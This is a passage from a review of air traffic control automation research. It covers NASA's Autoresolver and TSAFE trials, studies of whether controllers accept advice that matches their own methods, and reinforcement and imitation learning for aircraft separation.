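Other trials looked at what happens when the main resolver cannot handle a situation. In *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations*, Homola, Mercer and colleagues (2009) gave participants unusual events and sudden short-range conflicts at double and triple traffic, with and without TSAFE. Software handled the longer-range conflicts and routine tasks, so participants had to intervene in traffic they had not been controlling. In *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team*, Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013) studied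 how responsibility for a resolution passes between controller and software.

Aircraft without data link complicate automatic conflict resolution because a controller has to instruct them by voice. In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues tested this mix by raising the number of such aircraft from about 5 to 20 during a run, while software separated the other aircraft in the same airspace.

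### Can people be the backup?

The concept rests on the argument that, beyond some level of traffic, controllers cannot keep aircraft apart unaided, so software has to be responsible. The same limit means that controllers cannot take over if the software fails.

The 2007 results support the premise about unaided controllers, but they do not show that software must act alone. People who asked for advice did almost as well as the resolver by itself at triple traffic, and slightly better at double traffic. This supports human control only modestly, because someone who approves a resolution every 16 seconds and changes 3 percent of them is responsible mostly in name.

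The evidence on backup is stronger. The manual runs show roughly what would happen if the resolver failed while conflict detection kept working. Their results are probably too optimistic, because participants had been in charge from the start. Someone taking over partway through would know less about the traffic. Experiments with unreliable aids have found this "out-of-the-loop" problem.

If the resolver stopped, there would be some time to react. It deals with conflicts about eight minutes ahead, so it would already have solved most of those due in the next eight minutes. Managers could use that time to stop departures and keep aircraft out of the area. After that, at triple traffic, the controller would face three or four new conflicts a minute. About 60 of the 90 aircraft would have to leave the sector to bring traffic back to a level that participants handled well. An aircraft at 480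 knots covers 64 miles in eight minutes, so many would have left by then. But if the failure affected the whole centre, they would have flown into another sector with the same problem.

A failure of conflict detection would be worse. With normal labels, 90 aircraft made the display unreadable, so NASA dimmed every aircraft that was not in conflict. Participants saw mainly the aircraft that the software picked out. If detection had failed, they would have had to find conflicts among 90 faint symbols, and opening the labels would have brought back the clutter.

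The argument is less clear-cut at double traffic. Participants working manually averaged 1.8 losses of separation per half-hour, which is unacceptable, but their workload was moderate. A controller who kept practising and had a few minutes' warning might manage until traffic fell. No trial seems to have established the traffic level, between present-day and double, at which people stop being a safe backup. A provider that wanted to keep controllers as a backup would need to know this before it allowed more aircraft into a sector.

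In NASA's concept, TSAFE would take over if the Autoresolver failed, and the TCAS units on board the aircraft would back up both. Erzberger and colleagues wanted separate data links for the two ground programs, and cited an analysis suggesting that the risk of collision would be acceptably low at up to three times current traffic. The result depends on how independent the layers are. If one program misses one conflict in 1,000 and an independent backup misses one in 100 of those, only one in 100,000 gets past both. If the same fault disables both programs, the backup adds nothing. Both ground programs need to know where the aircraft are, and TCAS relies on the other aircraft's transponder. A failed transponder could therefore weaken all three layers at once, and later risk estimates for the concept were sensitive to how often transponders fail.

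### Why the concept was not adopted

Neither NASA nor the FAA seems to have published a decision to drop the concept, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most important is probably that American traffic in the mid-2020s is nowhere near three times its level of twenty years earlier. The 2007 trial found no benefit from the resolver at the traffic levels of the time. Participants working manually had no more losses of separation than those who could ask the resolver for advice, and they caused slightly less delay.

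Aircraft needed data links that could deliver a new route directly to their onboard systems, and controllers would still have had to handle unequipped aircraft by voice. Erzberger and colleagues proposed introducing the automation in steps, each allowing somewhat more traffic, but airlines would have had to pay for equipment before there was enough traffic to need it.

Proving safety was another obstacle, which Erzberger and colleagues call the major challenge. A few hours of simulation can show that a program is unsafe, but not that it fails less often than controllers do, because losses of separation are so rare in real traffic. The usual way to gather more evidence is to let software advise controllers for years, but that record would include the controllers' corrections and cover only traffic that people can handle.

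As of 2026, no air navigation service provider is known to use the Autoresolver or TSAFE to resolve conflicts in live traffic. Paielli and Bach, in *TSAFE Interface Control Document V 2.0*, describe TSAFE as a research prototype for alerting controllers, a much smaller role than the one Erzberger and Heere proposed. NASA also developed a version of TSAFE to give alerts in the airspace around airports. Research on the resolver continued, and NASA based later simulations on the concept.

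NASA has also continued to study automated separation with the software on board the aircraft. Wing, Prevot and colleagues had already compared airborne and ground-based separation in simulations with people, in *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*. A more recent NASA proposal, Digital Flight, would let highly automated aircraft separate themselves from each other in the same airspace as conventional traffic, if regulators can find a way to authorise it. In Europe, the ARGOS project at Maastricht is starting with routine traffic rather than traffic too heavy for people to handle.

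## Do controllers prefer advice that matches their own methods?

NASA's Autoresolver usually chose the workable manoeuvre that caused the least delay. A controller with good reasons to prefer another would have had to decide quickly whether to take the software's advice. Since the early 2010s, researchers at Delft University of Technology and their partners have tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles what they would have done themselves.

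*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines strategic conformance as the degree to which the software's behaviour and apparent reasoning match those of the person using it. The match can be in the solution or in the reasoning, but a controller sees only the solution and has to guess at the reasoning.

Advice can conform to a controller's methods and still be wrong. Software that copies a controller also copies that controller's mistakes, and Westin does not expect its solutions to be better than the controller's own. Conformance also differs from transparency, which is how far the software shows how and why it arrived at its advice. Conformance may increase trust, meaning the controller's willingness to rely on the advice, whether or not that trust is warranted.

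### One conflict, two safe solutions

Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, both at 35,000 feet and 480 knots. Each is 64 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross, so if nobody acts they will meet there in eight minutes.

One controller turns A 10 degrees to the right to pass behind B. The closest-approach formula that conflict probes use gives a minimum distance of about 7.9 miles. A 5-degree turn would give just under 4 miles, which is too little. After the crossing, the controller turns A back towards its route. If A returns at the same angle, the detour adds about 2 miles, or 15 seconds.

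Another controller tells A to descend to 34,000 feet and lets it climb again after the crossing. This keeps the two aircraft 1,000 feet apart. A flies almost no extra distance, though it probably burns a little more fuel at the lower level.

Both solutions are safe, and each takes two instructions. The first controller may want to keep 34,000 feet free for someone else. The second may prefer a method that does not depend on the wind or on either aircraft's speed. A program that counts only delay would recommend the descent, while one that also penalises level changes might recommend the turn.

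Westin lists several valid ways to resolve a right-angle conflict, even without level changes. One is to follow ICAO's right-of-way rule and turn the aircraft that has the other on its right, so that it passes behind. Many controllers disregard that rule and turn either aircraft behind the other, because the pair then needs little monitoring. Others turn both aircraft slightly to share the detour.

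### MUFASA: controllers judge their own solutions

The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own methods, without building any advisory software. Its researchers, including Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, recorded controllers' solutions and later replayed them to the same controllers as the computer's advice. This gave an exact match to each controller's solutions, which an algorithm written to imitate controllers could only have approximated. The team published early results in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), and Westin's thesis gives a full account.

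Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. They had 2.5 years of experience on average, and three were still in training. In the first week, each controller worked through 16 short traffic scenarios without advice. Each scenario contained one of four planned conflicts. The researchers used each conflict four times, rotating the whole traffic picture and renaming the waypoints to disguise the repetition. All the aircraft flew at the same level, and controllers could change only headings and speeds. When a controller selected an aircraft, a ring around it, called the Solution Space Diagram, showed which headings would lead to a conflict.

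The controllers returned in the fourth week to work with what they believed was an automated adviser. It selected an aircraft and proposed a new heading, a new speed or both, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the proposal. Half of the 512 advisories were the controller's own earlier solutions to the same conflict, and the other half were a colleague's different but safe solutions. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

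| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average rating | +0.23 | −0.23 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Traffic affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0 percent in light traffic. Westin suspects that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice, and time pressure probably had a similar effect in NASA's first resolver trial.

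Personal style may not fully explain why controllers accepted more of their own solutions than of their colleagues'. Westin notes that the geometry of the conflicts favoured some solutions over others. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers turn aircraft A and four turn aircraft B. The 12 must then receive the less popular turn as their "different" advice, and only the other four receive the popular one. If the popular turn is better, controllers will accept more of their own solutions even if none of them has a personal style. Separating the two explanations requires comparing personal advice with the group's usual solution, as a later project did.

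### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that replayed their own solutions (61 according to TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*). They might have been inconsistent, found a better solution with practice, or objected to taking advice from a computer.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each solved a disguised right-angle conflict four times. Seven usually turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four usually turned it in front, and three did each equally often. They were less consistent in the details, and only three regularly turned the same aircraft to the right.

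This makes controllers' inconsistency a plausible reason for many of the rejections. A controller may always want one aircraft to pass behind the other but not care much which one turns or by how many degrees. An exact replay of the controller's earlier solution therefore includes details that the controller might choose differently the next day.

The team also tested whether controllers object to advice because it comes from a computer. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed sometimes to another controller and sometimes to automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so the test could reveal little difference in acceptance between the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the advice attributed to a controller as slightly safer and closer to their own methods. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

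The nine trainees accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their usual solution (77.8 percent) and 12 of the 18 that did not (66.7 percent). *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) cites this as a sign that controllers prefer matching advice, but notes that the result was not statistically significant.

### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

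MAHALO, a later European project, used machine learning to produce some of its advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analyse data from 32 of them. The controllers averaged 21 years of experience in Italy and 17 in Sweden, far more than the Shannon group.

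Each controller first solved six conflicts, six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- For group advice, they trained a neural network on the controllers' combined solutions. It took images of the Solution Space Diagram and predicted which aircraft controllers would turn, and by roughly how many degrees.
- They had hoped to train a network for each controller in the same way, but there was too little data. Instead, they built the personal models from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.
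- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' solutions. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, adjusted an existing avoidance algorithm to prevent losses of separation with as little deviation as possible.

Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and gave heading advice for two of the conflicts. They saw each conflict nine times, once for each combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading or change the aircraft's level instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright.

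| Conflict | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, routes crossing at 68 degrees | Optimised advice rated above personal and group advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised advice rated above group advice |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group advice rated above optimised advice |

Personal advice therefore had a clear advantage over group advice in only one of the four cases. This is weak support for the idea that controllers want software to learn their individual style. However, the test was not entirely fair, because the researchers had only six solutions per conflict from each controller, and most controllers had varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the separation they left.

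The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early, with a small turn that would keep the aircraft about 7 miles apart, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10 miles. The Italian controllers seem to have liked the early, small turn, even though it was not based on their own solutions.

CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the European Union's summary of the project, reports that controllers were more open to systems that matched their preferred solutions. This is accurate for the Swedish results but not for the Italian ones. The summary adds that controllers did not want to accept every proposal without inspecting it first.

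### The separation margin

Controllers' preferred separation margin seemed to matter more consistently. They may find a solution wasteful if it leaves more space between aircraft than they normally would, such as 10 miles instead of 7, and uncomfortably close if it leaves less.

Westin and colleagues split the controllers in each country in half by how close each controller's average margin was to the one in the optimised advice. The closer half generally responded more positively. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the fullest explanation, the closer half typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. In the corresponding Swedish case, the medians were 1.1 miles for the closer half and 3.2 miles for the other.

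This pattern is probably real, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each half contained only seven or nine people. If the researchers compared all seven measures for every conflict and level of explanation, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance. They report 11 significant differences, but in one of them, from an Italian case, the controllers whose margins were further from the advice agreed with it more.

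If this finding holds up, a program could personalise its advice simply by letting each controller set a preferred margin, within safe limits. It would not need to learn anything else about how that controller works. Westin and colleagues suggest exploring adjustable settings of this kind.

### Do explanations help?

MAHALO's simplest display showed only the advised heading. The second added the Solution Space Diagram, and the third also gave a written explanation that included the target separation. The researchers expected more explanation to improve controllers' responses, but they found no significant overall effect and a slight trend in the opposite direction.

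The separation margin may explain why. A controller who prefers 7 miles and reads that the advice aims for 10.5 can immediately see the difference. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help controllers judge advice, not make them more likely to accept it. By that standard, lower acceptance is a good result if the advice was poor.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested explanations in a project called ARTIMATION, with 21 participants split almost evenly between experts and students. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, an optimiser that repeatedly selects and recombines the best of many candidate solutions. Participants watched a 45-second recording of traffic, then studied the proposed solution for up to a minute and drew the one they would use. There were three displays:

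- The "black box" showed the new flight paths and the instructions for each aircraft, without any explanation.
- The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with an alternative and the latest safe moment to act.

All the experts and six of the ten students preferred the black box. Experts said it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Students trusted the advice more than experts did and found all three displays more acceptable.

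Participants' reasons for rejecting advice often concerned time and control. Checking an unfamiliar solution takes time that a controller may not have. One controller was reluctant to accept someone else's solution in case it went wrong and he could not recover quickly. Others, mostly students, said a different solution made them doubt their own. Most participants saw little use for advice on conflicts between two aircraft, which they could solve easily, but thought it might help with three or more.

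These comments suggest that controllers most want advice in the conflicts that leave them the least time to read an explanation. Hurter and colleagues recommend giving explanations mainly in training, debriefing and less urgent work. However, their participants each saw the displays for a couple of hours at most, and experts already knew tools that resembled the black box. They might have valued the heat map more after using it for a month.

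*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a simpler explanation can help during live control. The researchers asked controllers to think aloud while two programs, Hawk and Falcon, controlled simulated traffic. Hawk is rule-based and plans only its next clearance, while Falcon optimises complete plans for several aircraft together. The display marked the other aircraft that each program treated as relevant to its decision, and also showed Falcon's planned paths.

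Controllers could use this to identify specific faults. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. A controller called this "basically nothing". Controllers also could not see why Hawk kept another aircraft on an assigned heading after it could have resumed its own navigation. They found Falcon's plans useful but harder to take in.

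Procter and colleagues found that controllers who were shown how a program worked could decide whether to trust it, and sometimes they didn't. A program could be safe and easy to follow but fall short of their standards of good controlling. They grew more negative as the lapses recurred. These findings are preliminary and come from comments, not measured performance.

### The case for personalised advice, and its problems

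An advisory tool saves little work if controllers reject most of its advice, because they then have to evaluate the advice and solve the conflict anyway. If a conflict takes 20 seconds to solve without help, MUFASA's response times and acceptance rates imply an average of 4.9 + 0.25 × 20 = 9.9 seconds with matching advice and 5.9 + 0.434 × 20 = 14.6 seconds with a colleague's solutions. Saving nearly five seconds per conflict would be useful in a busy sector, provided that the solutions are equally good.

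The survey concludes that individually personalised models tend to have the highest acceptance rates. This overstates the evidence, because MUFASA used recordings rather than a model, and personalised advice did better only some of the time in MAHALO. The survey also describes a comparison of just two controllers in experiments by Guleria and colleagues. The consistent, experienced controller accepted another controller's solution only if it looked identical to their own, while the one with less radar experience was more flexible.

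Inconsistent controllers are a problem for any program that learns from them. In an earlier experiment described by Westin and colleagues, neural networks trained separately on each of 12 novices predicted individual choices better than a network trained on the whole group, and they did best with the most consistent novices. But according to the survey, Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts to model just two controllers, and those models predicted only heading changes, although the survey cites other studies in which controllers preferred to change flight levels.

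Personalised software may also repeat a controller's bad habits. A conflict probe can block unsafe proposals, but it would not stop the software from always acting late or turning aircraft further than necessary. A controller who sees the software make the same choice they would may take this as confirmation, even though the software learned it from them.

Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO was designed to test whether controllers would notice unsafe advice. MUFASA's researchers told participants that every advisory would solve the conflict. The acceptance rates therefore measure how willing controllers were to take sound advice, not how well they would judge faulty advice. Controllers might check advice in a familiar style less carefully, which could make errors harder to spot.

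At a handover, the incoming controller has to understand the existing plan, and tactical and planning controllers have to understand each other, which is partly why training reduces differences in style. Software tuned to one person would preserve those differences, and might propose something that makes sense to the tactical controller but puzzles the planner. This objection isn't decisive, because controllers already inherit plans from colleagues with other habits, but it favours advice based on what a whole group does. Experts can also write rules for such advice directly, and the JARVIS project has compared expert-written with learned advice.

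Matching a controller can also mean giving up a more efficient solution. Guleria and colleagues tried a compromise, scoring each candidate for both conformance and efficiency and choosing the one with the highest weighted total. With invented scores and equal weights, it works like this:

| Candidate | Conformance | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's usual solution | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
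| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Most efficient solution | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Controllers in the survey liked the matching advice best, the compromise almost as much, and the purely efficient advice least. The compromise's high rating is encouraging because a small loss of conformance may allow a larger gain in efficiency.

Westin and colleagues also suggest starting with advice that closely matches each controller's own methods, then gradually shifting to more efficient solutions as trust grows. This might make a new tool easier to introduce, but a controller who trusts software because it keeps agreeing has learned little about whether it is right when it disagrees. It would be safer to tell controllers that the advice is changing and show them how the new solutions perform. No trial seems to have tested such a gradual shift over months of work.

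### Natural-looking advice, or no advice at all

Controllers may care more about shared standards than about their personal style. Kent and colleagues write that controllers expect standard traffic flows, tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres. Optimisers often produce erratic paths that satisfy every mathematical constraint but are hard to put into standard radio phrases. A designer can avoid many of these paths without modelling individual controllers, for example by allowing only headings in five-degree steps and limiting the number of turns.

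In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) describe a program that searches for conflict-free routes that are as straight as possible, with few turns and no sharp ones. Its fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds to find a route in a Dutch sector, quick enough for a controller to try out changes without waiting. The search follows explicit steps that a person can inspect. Zou and colleagues did not test whether controllers find the routes natural or the steps understandable.

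Software can also show only which options are safe and leave the choice to the controller. The Solution Space Diagram does this when it appears without an advisory. According to Zou and colleagues, EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre introduced a display based on the same idea, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, in 2024. In the earlier example, such a display would show that a 5-degree right turn for A is unsafe and a 10-degree turn is safe, and the controller could still choose the descent.

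Displays that leave the choice of solution to controllers let each one use their own method, and the software needs no model of anyone's style. But the controller still has to do the work of choosing, and Zou and colleagues note that such displays often do not lead to the most efficient solution.

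## Conflict resolution by reinforcement learning

A display of safe headings leaves the controller to find an efficient one, but software can also learn to make that choice by practice. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. NASA's researchers specified which aircraft should turn in each kind of conflict for the Autoresolver, but reinforcement learning does not require people to write such rules. A program of this kind produced MAHALO's optimised advice, but most research on the method has not involved controllers.

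### States, actions and episodes

Researchers must define four things before training starts. The state is the information the agent gets at each step, such as positions and speeds. The actions are the instructions it can choose from, plus the option of doing nothing. The reward is a score for what happens after each action. An episode is one run of the simulation, which ends when the aircraft have left the sector or time runs out. The agent's policy gives a probability for each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of weights that are set during training.

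In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) study a small version of the problem, with two aircraft at the same level. For each aircraft, the state contains the turns needed to point at the next two waypoints, the distance from the centre of the route, and the time since the last instruction. It also includes the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. The agent can turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It chooses one of these five actions every six seconds, the interval between British radar updates, and each episode lasts 30 minutes.

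Here, one agent instructs both aircraft, much as a controller would, but the number of instructions it can choose from grows with the number of aircraft. Carvell and colleagues estimate that a controller has between 100 and 200 possible instructions for each aircraft. An agent handling ten aircraft would have to choose among more than 1,000 at every step.

The usual alternative is to make every aircraft an agent that runs a copy of the same network and chooses only its own actions. Dalmau, a researcher at EUROCONTROL, models air traffic control this way, as a game in which a team of aircraft cooperates to stay separated efficiently. Each agent's list of actions stays short however many aircraft there are, but training is harder because the other aircraft change their behaviour as they learn. The method also suits control centres poorly, because a controller with one radio frequency cannot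 give ten instructions at once.

Some researchers train an agent to fly a single aircraft through traffic that never reacts to it. This makes training simpler, but the agent gets no practice coordinating with other aircraft.

### What the agent maximises

The agent's goal is the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

Here π is the policy, t counts the steps of an episode, T is the number of steps, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E means the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A common choice is 0.99, but its effect depends on how long a step lasts. With 12-second steps, a loss of separation five minutes ahead has 78 percent of its undiscounted weight (0.99²⁵). With one-second steps it has only 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰), so the agent has little incentive to act early unless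 the reward also penalises the conflict as soon as it is predictable.

Many researchers train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the network a little at a time by maximising a "clipped" objective:

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

- θ stands for the network's weights.
- ρₜ is the probability that the new policy gives to the action taken at step t, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it.
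- Aₜ, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the agent had estimated for that state.
- ε sets how far the policy can usefully move in one update, and is often 0.2. The clip function keeps ρₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Suppose that in some state the old policy turned an aircraft right 30 percent of the time, and the turn worked out better than expected. Raising its probability improves the objective, but only up to 36 percent. If the turn worked out worse than expected, lowering its probability improves the objective only down to 24 percent. This limits how much a few lucky or unlucky episodes can change the policy. Because the formula takes the minimum, changing the probability in the wrong direction still lowers the objective by the full amount.

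The reward determines how the agent learns to control traffic. Suppose it deducts 10 points for a loss of separation and 0.1 points for an instruction. An instruction that cuts the chance of a loss by p avoids an average deduction of 10p points, so to maximize its expected reward, the agent should give the instruction only if p is more than 1 percentage point. If one instruction would remove a 0.9 percent risk, the agent should do nothing, and about nine in 1,000 such cases would end in a loss of separation.

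No controller would accept that. Raising the penalty for a loss of separation to 1,000 points lowers the threshold to 0.01 percentage points, but the agent will then give many instructions for conflicts that would almost certainly not have led to a loss. A designer has to set a numerical trade-off between safety and workload, which controllers never have to do.

### Brittain and Wei's agents in BlueSky

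Brittain and Wei's *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019) is the main early example. They trained their agents in BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator from TU Delft that can run faster than real time and models the performance of different aircraft types. All the aircraft were Boeing 747-400s on fixed routes, and the agents could change only speed. Every 12 seconds, each agent chose the minimum cruise speed, the maximum cruise speed or its current speed. They used two layouts, one with three routes and two crossings and one with two routes that merged. In each episode, 30 aircraft entered at random intervals.

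All the agents shared one network. Its inputs were the aircraft's own speed, acceleration, route, and distances to its goal and the crossing, and the same details for the three closest aircraft that could still come into conflict with it. A layer of 32 units condensed the other aircraft's data, and two layers of 256 units combined it with the aircraft's own. The outputs were a probability for each speed and an estimate of future reward, which PPO uses to calculate the advantage.

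An agent lost 1 point for every step it spent within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft. Between 3 and 10 miles it lost 0.1 − 0.005d points a step, where d is the distance in miles. Speed changes carried no penalty. At 4 miles, a permitted distance, the agent lost 0.08 points a step, so it lost as many points in two and a half minutes there as in 12 seconds of lost separation. The small penalties helped the agents learn, but a controller would weigh the two situations differently.

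Brittain and Wei tested each policy on 200 episodes, after 5,000 training episodes for the merge and 20,000 for the crossings. All 30 aircraft got through the merge safely in every test. At the crossings, an average of 29.99 out of 30 aircraft, or 99.97 percent, got through without a loss of separation. Brittain and Wei describe this as the percentage of conflicts resolved, but some of those aircraft may never have been in conflict. The average and its standard deviation of 0.141 are consistent with a single loss of separation, between two aircraft, in the 200 episodes.

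This was an encouraging start, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Brittain and Wei did not compare their agents with any other method, and they tested them on the routes used in training. BlueSky's designers had not planned for reinforcement learning, which needs huge amounts of simulated traffic. The follow-up paper, *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), used several copies of the simulator running in parallel.

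### Results from 2025 and 2026

Agents trained on one set of routes may fail on another. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) tried to prevent this by training on two routes that crossed at a different angle in each episode. They presented it at the SESAR Innovation Days, a European research conference, in December 2025. Their network is a transformer, the design behind large language models. It handles each nearby aircraft as a separate input, so the number of aircraft can vary.

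The simulated aircraft were air taxis that could hover and had desired speeds of 60 to 120 knots. The agents could change speed in steps of 5 knots, once a second. Aziz and Wei compared their simplest transformer with an earlier network design over 1,000 episodes, counting a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet. Time in loss of separation is the total time that all pairs of aircraft spent less than 5 nautical miles apart.

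| Layout | Near-collisions per episode, earlier design | Transformer | Loss of separation per episode, earlier design | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (as in training) | 0.081 | 0.005 | 2,191 s | 1,016 s |
| Three routes merging | 0.005 | 0.001 | 225 s | 30 s |
| A merge followed by a crossing | 0.010 | 0 | 556 s | 97 s |
| Random routes | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1,486 s | 1,569 s |

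The transformer clearly performed better on the new merging layouts. It also kept aircraft within 10 knots of their desired speeds 70 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the earlier design. On random routes, however, its aircraft spent slightly longer in loss of separation, even though Aziz and Wei let aircraft that had lost separation leave that test early if they could slow to a stop.

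Aziz and Wei emphasise that near-collisions almost never occurred, but an air navigation service provider would look first at loss of separation, which averaged 11 minutes per episode across the four layouts. This was partly because speed changes alone cannot resolve every conflict and up to 20 aircraft shared a sector about 60 miles across. The result is better evidence of how well the agents adapted to new layouts than of whether they could do a controller's job.

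*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that controls one aircraft and can change its heading, speed and level together, which gives 27 combinations. The other aircraft fly straight at constant speed and do not react. Li and colleagues argue that most policies settle on one manoeuvre and have no good alternative when something blocks it. Their program, Diffusion-AC, starts from random scores for the 27 actions and refines them in ten steps, a technique borrowed from image generators. This lets several different manoeuvres keep high scores.

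They tested it against established learning methods, with 1,000 episodes at each of three traffic levels. These are the results with 48 other aircraft:

| Method | Reached its goal | Lost separation | Near-collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-AC | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Safe-DQN-X | 91.2% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| PPO | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Rainbow-DQN | 90.3% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

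Diffusion-AC was much safer than PPO but ran out of time far more often, so the two reached their goals almost equally often. When Li and colleagues replaced the diffusion policy with an ordinary one, the share of episodes with a loss of separation rose from 2.8 to 12.3 percent, which supports their explanation. Training in gradually denser traffic also helped, since the share was 6.4 percent without it.

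The best of these agents lost separation on about one flight in 36, and on one in 500 when there were only 24 other aircraft. Both rates are far too high for real traffic, although a controller could also move the other aircraft, which this agent cannot do.

In *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025) tried to shorten training by starting agents in a simple simulator before moving them to a detailed one. With 60 percent of the training in the simple simulator, the SAC algorithm earned 24 percent more reward in the detailed one and took 20 percent less time to train. Another algorithm, PPO, gained nothing or did slightly worse. Moec and colleagues suggest that SAC benefits because it stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly.

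### Online action-stacking

The agents described so far could give any number of instructions. Carvell and colleagues first trained an agent to steer two aircraft along their routes with no penalty for instructions. It gave an average of 113 instructions in a 30-minute episode, or one every 16 seconds, and often turned an aircraft left and then right again to stay on the centreline.

They then added a penalty that starts at 1 point when the agent gives an instruction and falls by 0.1 at each step, reaching zero after a minute. A single instruction adds up to a penalty of 5.5 points. Seven 10-degree turns a minute apart add up to 38.5 points, but seven at consecutive steps add up to only 11.5, because each new turn restarts the countdown. The agent therefore learns to stay silent most of the time and give its instructions in bursts. The average fell to 14.5 per episode.

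Seven small turns in quick succession are still impractical for a pilot, so online action-stacking merges them once the trained agent is in use. The program pauses the simulated aircraft and queries the policy for an action. If the policy outputs a 10-degree right turn, the program updates the aircraft's target heading and queries the policy again. It stops when the policy selects either no action or an instruction for the other aircraft. The program then issues the total as one instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees". It can likewise combine fifteen 1,000-foot climbs into one 15,000-foot climb.

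Stacking halved the number of instructions again, to 7.2 per episode. Carvell and colleagues also trained an agent that could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly, which required a choice of 37 actions for the two aircraft. It averaged 6.3 instructions, not significantly fewer than the stacked agent. For simple navigation, the stacked agent did about as well with five actions.

Keeping the two aircraft apart was harder. The reward penalised a small predicted distance between them even while they were still far apart, on the principle that separation should hold if the controller gives no further instructions. After more than 30 million training steps, the stacked agent lost separation in one of 100 test episodes and the 37-action agent in nine. If the two policies were equally safe, a difference this large would occur about one time in 50. But each result comes from a single trained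 policy, and another training run might have turned out differently.

The stacked agent also averaged 81 instructions per episode in this task, or one every 22 seconds for two aircraft, compared with 126 for the other agent. A controller would need only a few. Action-stacking turns small steps into usable instructions, but an agent whose decisions keep changing will still issue too many.

### Learning from controllers' decisions

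Software can also learn from recordings of controllers at work, which researchers call imitation learning. The policy gets no reward. Training adjusts its weights so that it gives high probability to what the controllers actually did, by minimising:

−(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of recorded decisions, sᵢ is the traffic state at decision i, and aᵢ is the controller's choice.

A model trained on recordings of controllers can learn their habits, such as tidy headings, standard flows and sensible timing, which are hard to express as a reward. But recordings contain few instructions. If a flight takes 15 minutes to cross a sector, the radar updates 150 times, and the controller may instruct the pilot three times. A model that always recommends doing nothing would agree with the controller 98 percent of the time. Researchers can limit training to the moments when controllers acted,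 but the model then does not learn when to act.

A recording also does not show what would have happened if the controller had done something else. Dangerous situations are rare in the data because controllers prevent them, so a model trained on recordings that makes a small mistake may soon encounter traffic unlike any in its training data. A simulator can generate thousands of such situations, and the agent can learn from its own mistakes without hurting anyone. Reinforcement learning is therefore better suited to rare events, if the simulator represents them properly.

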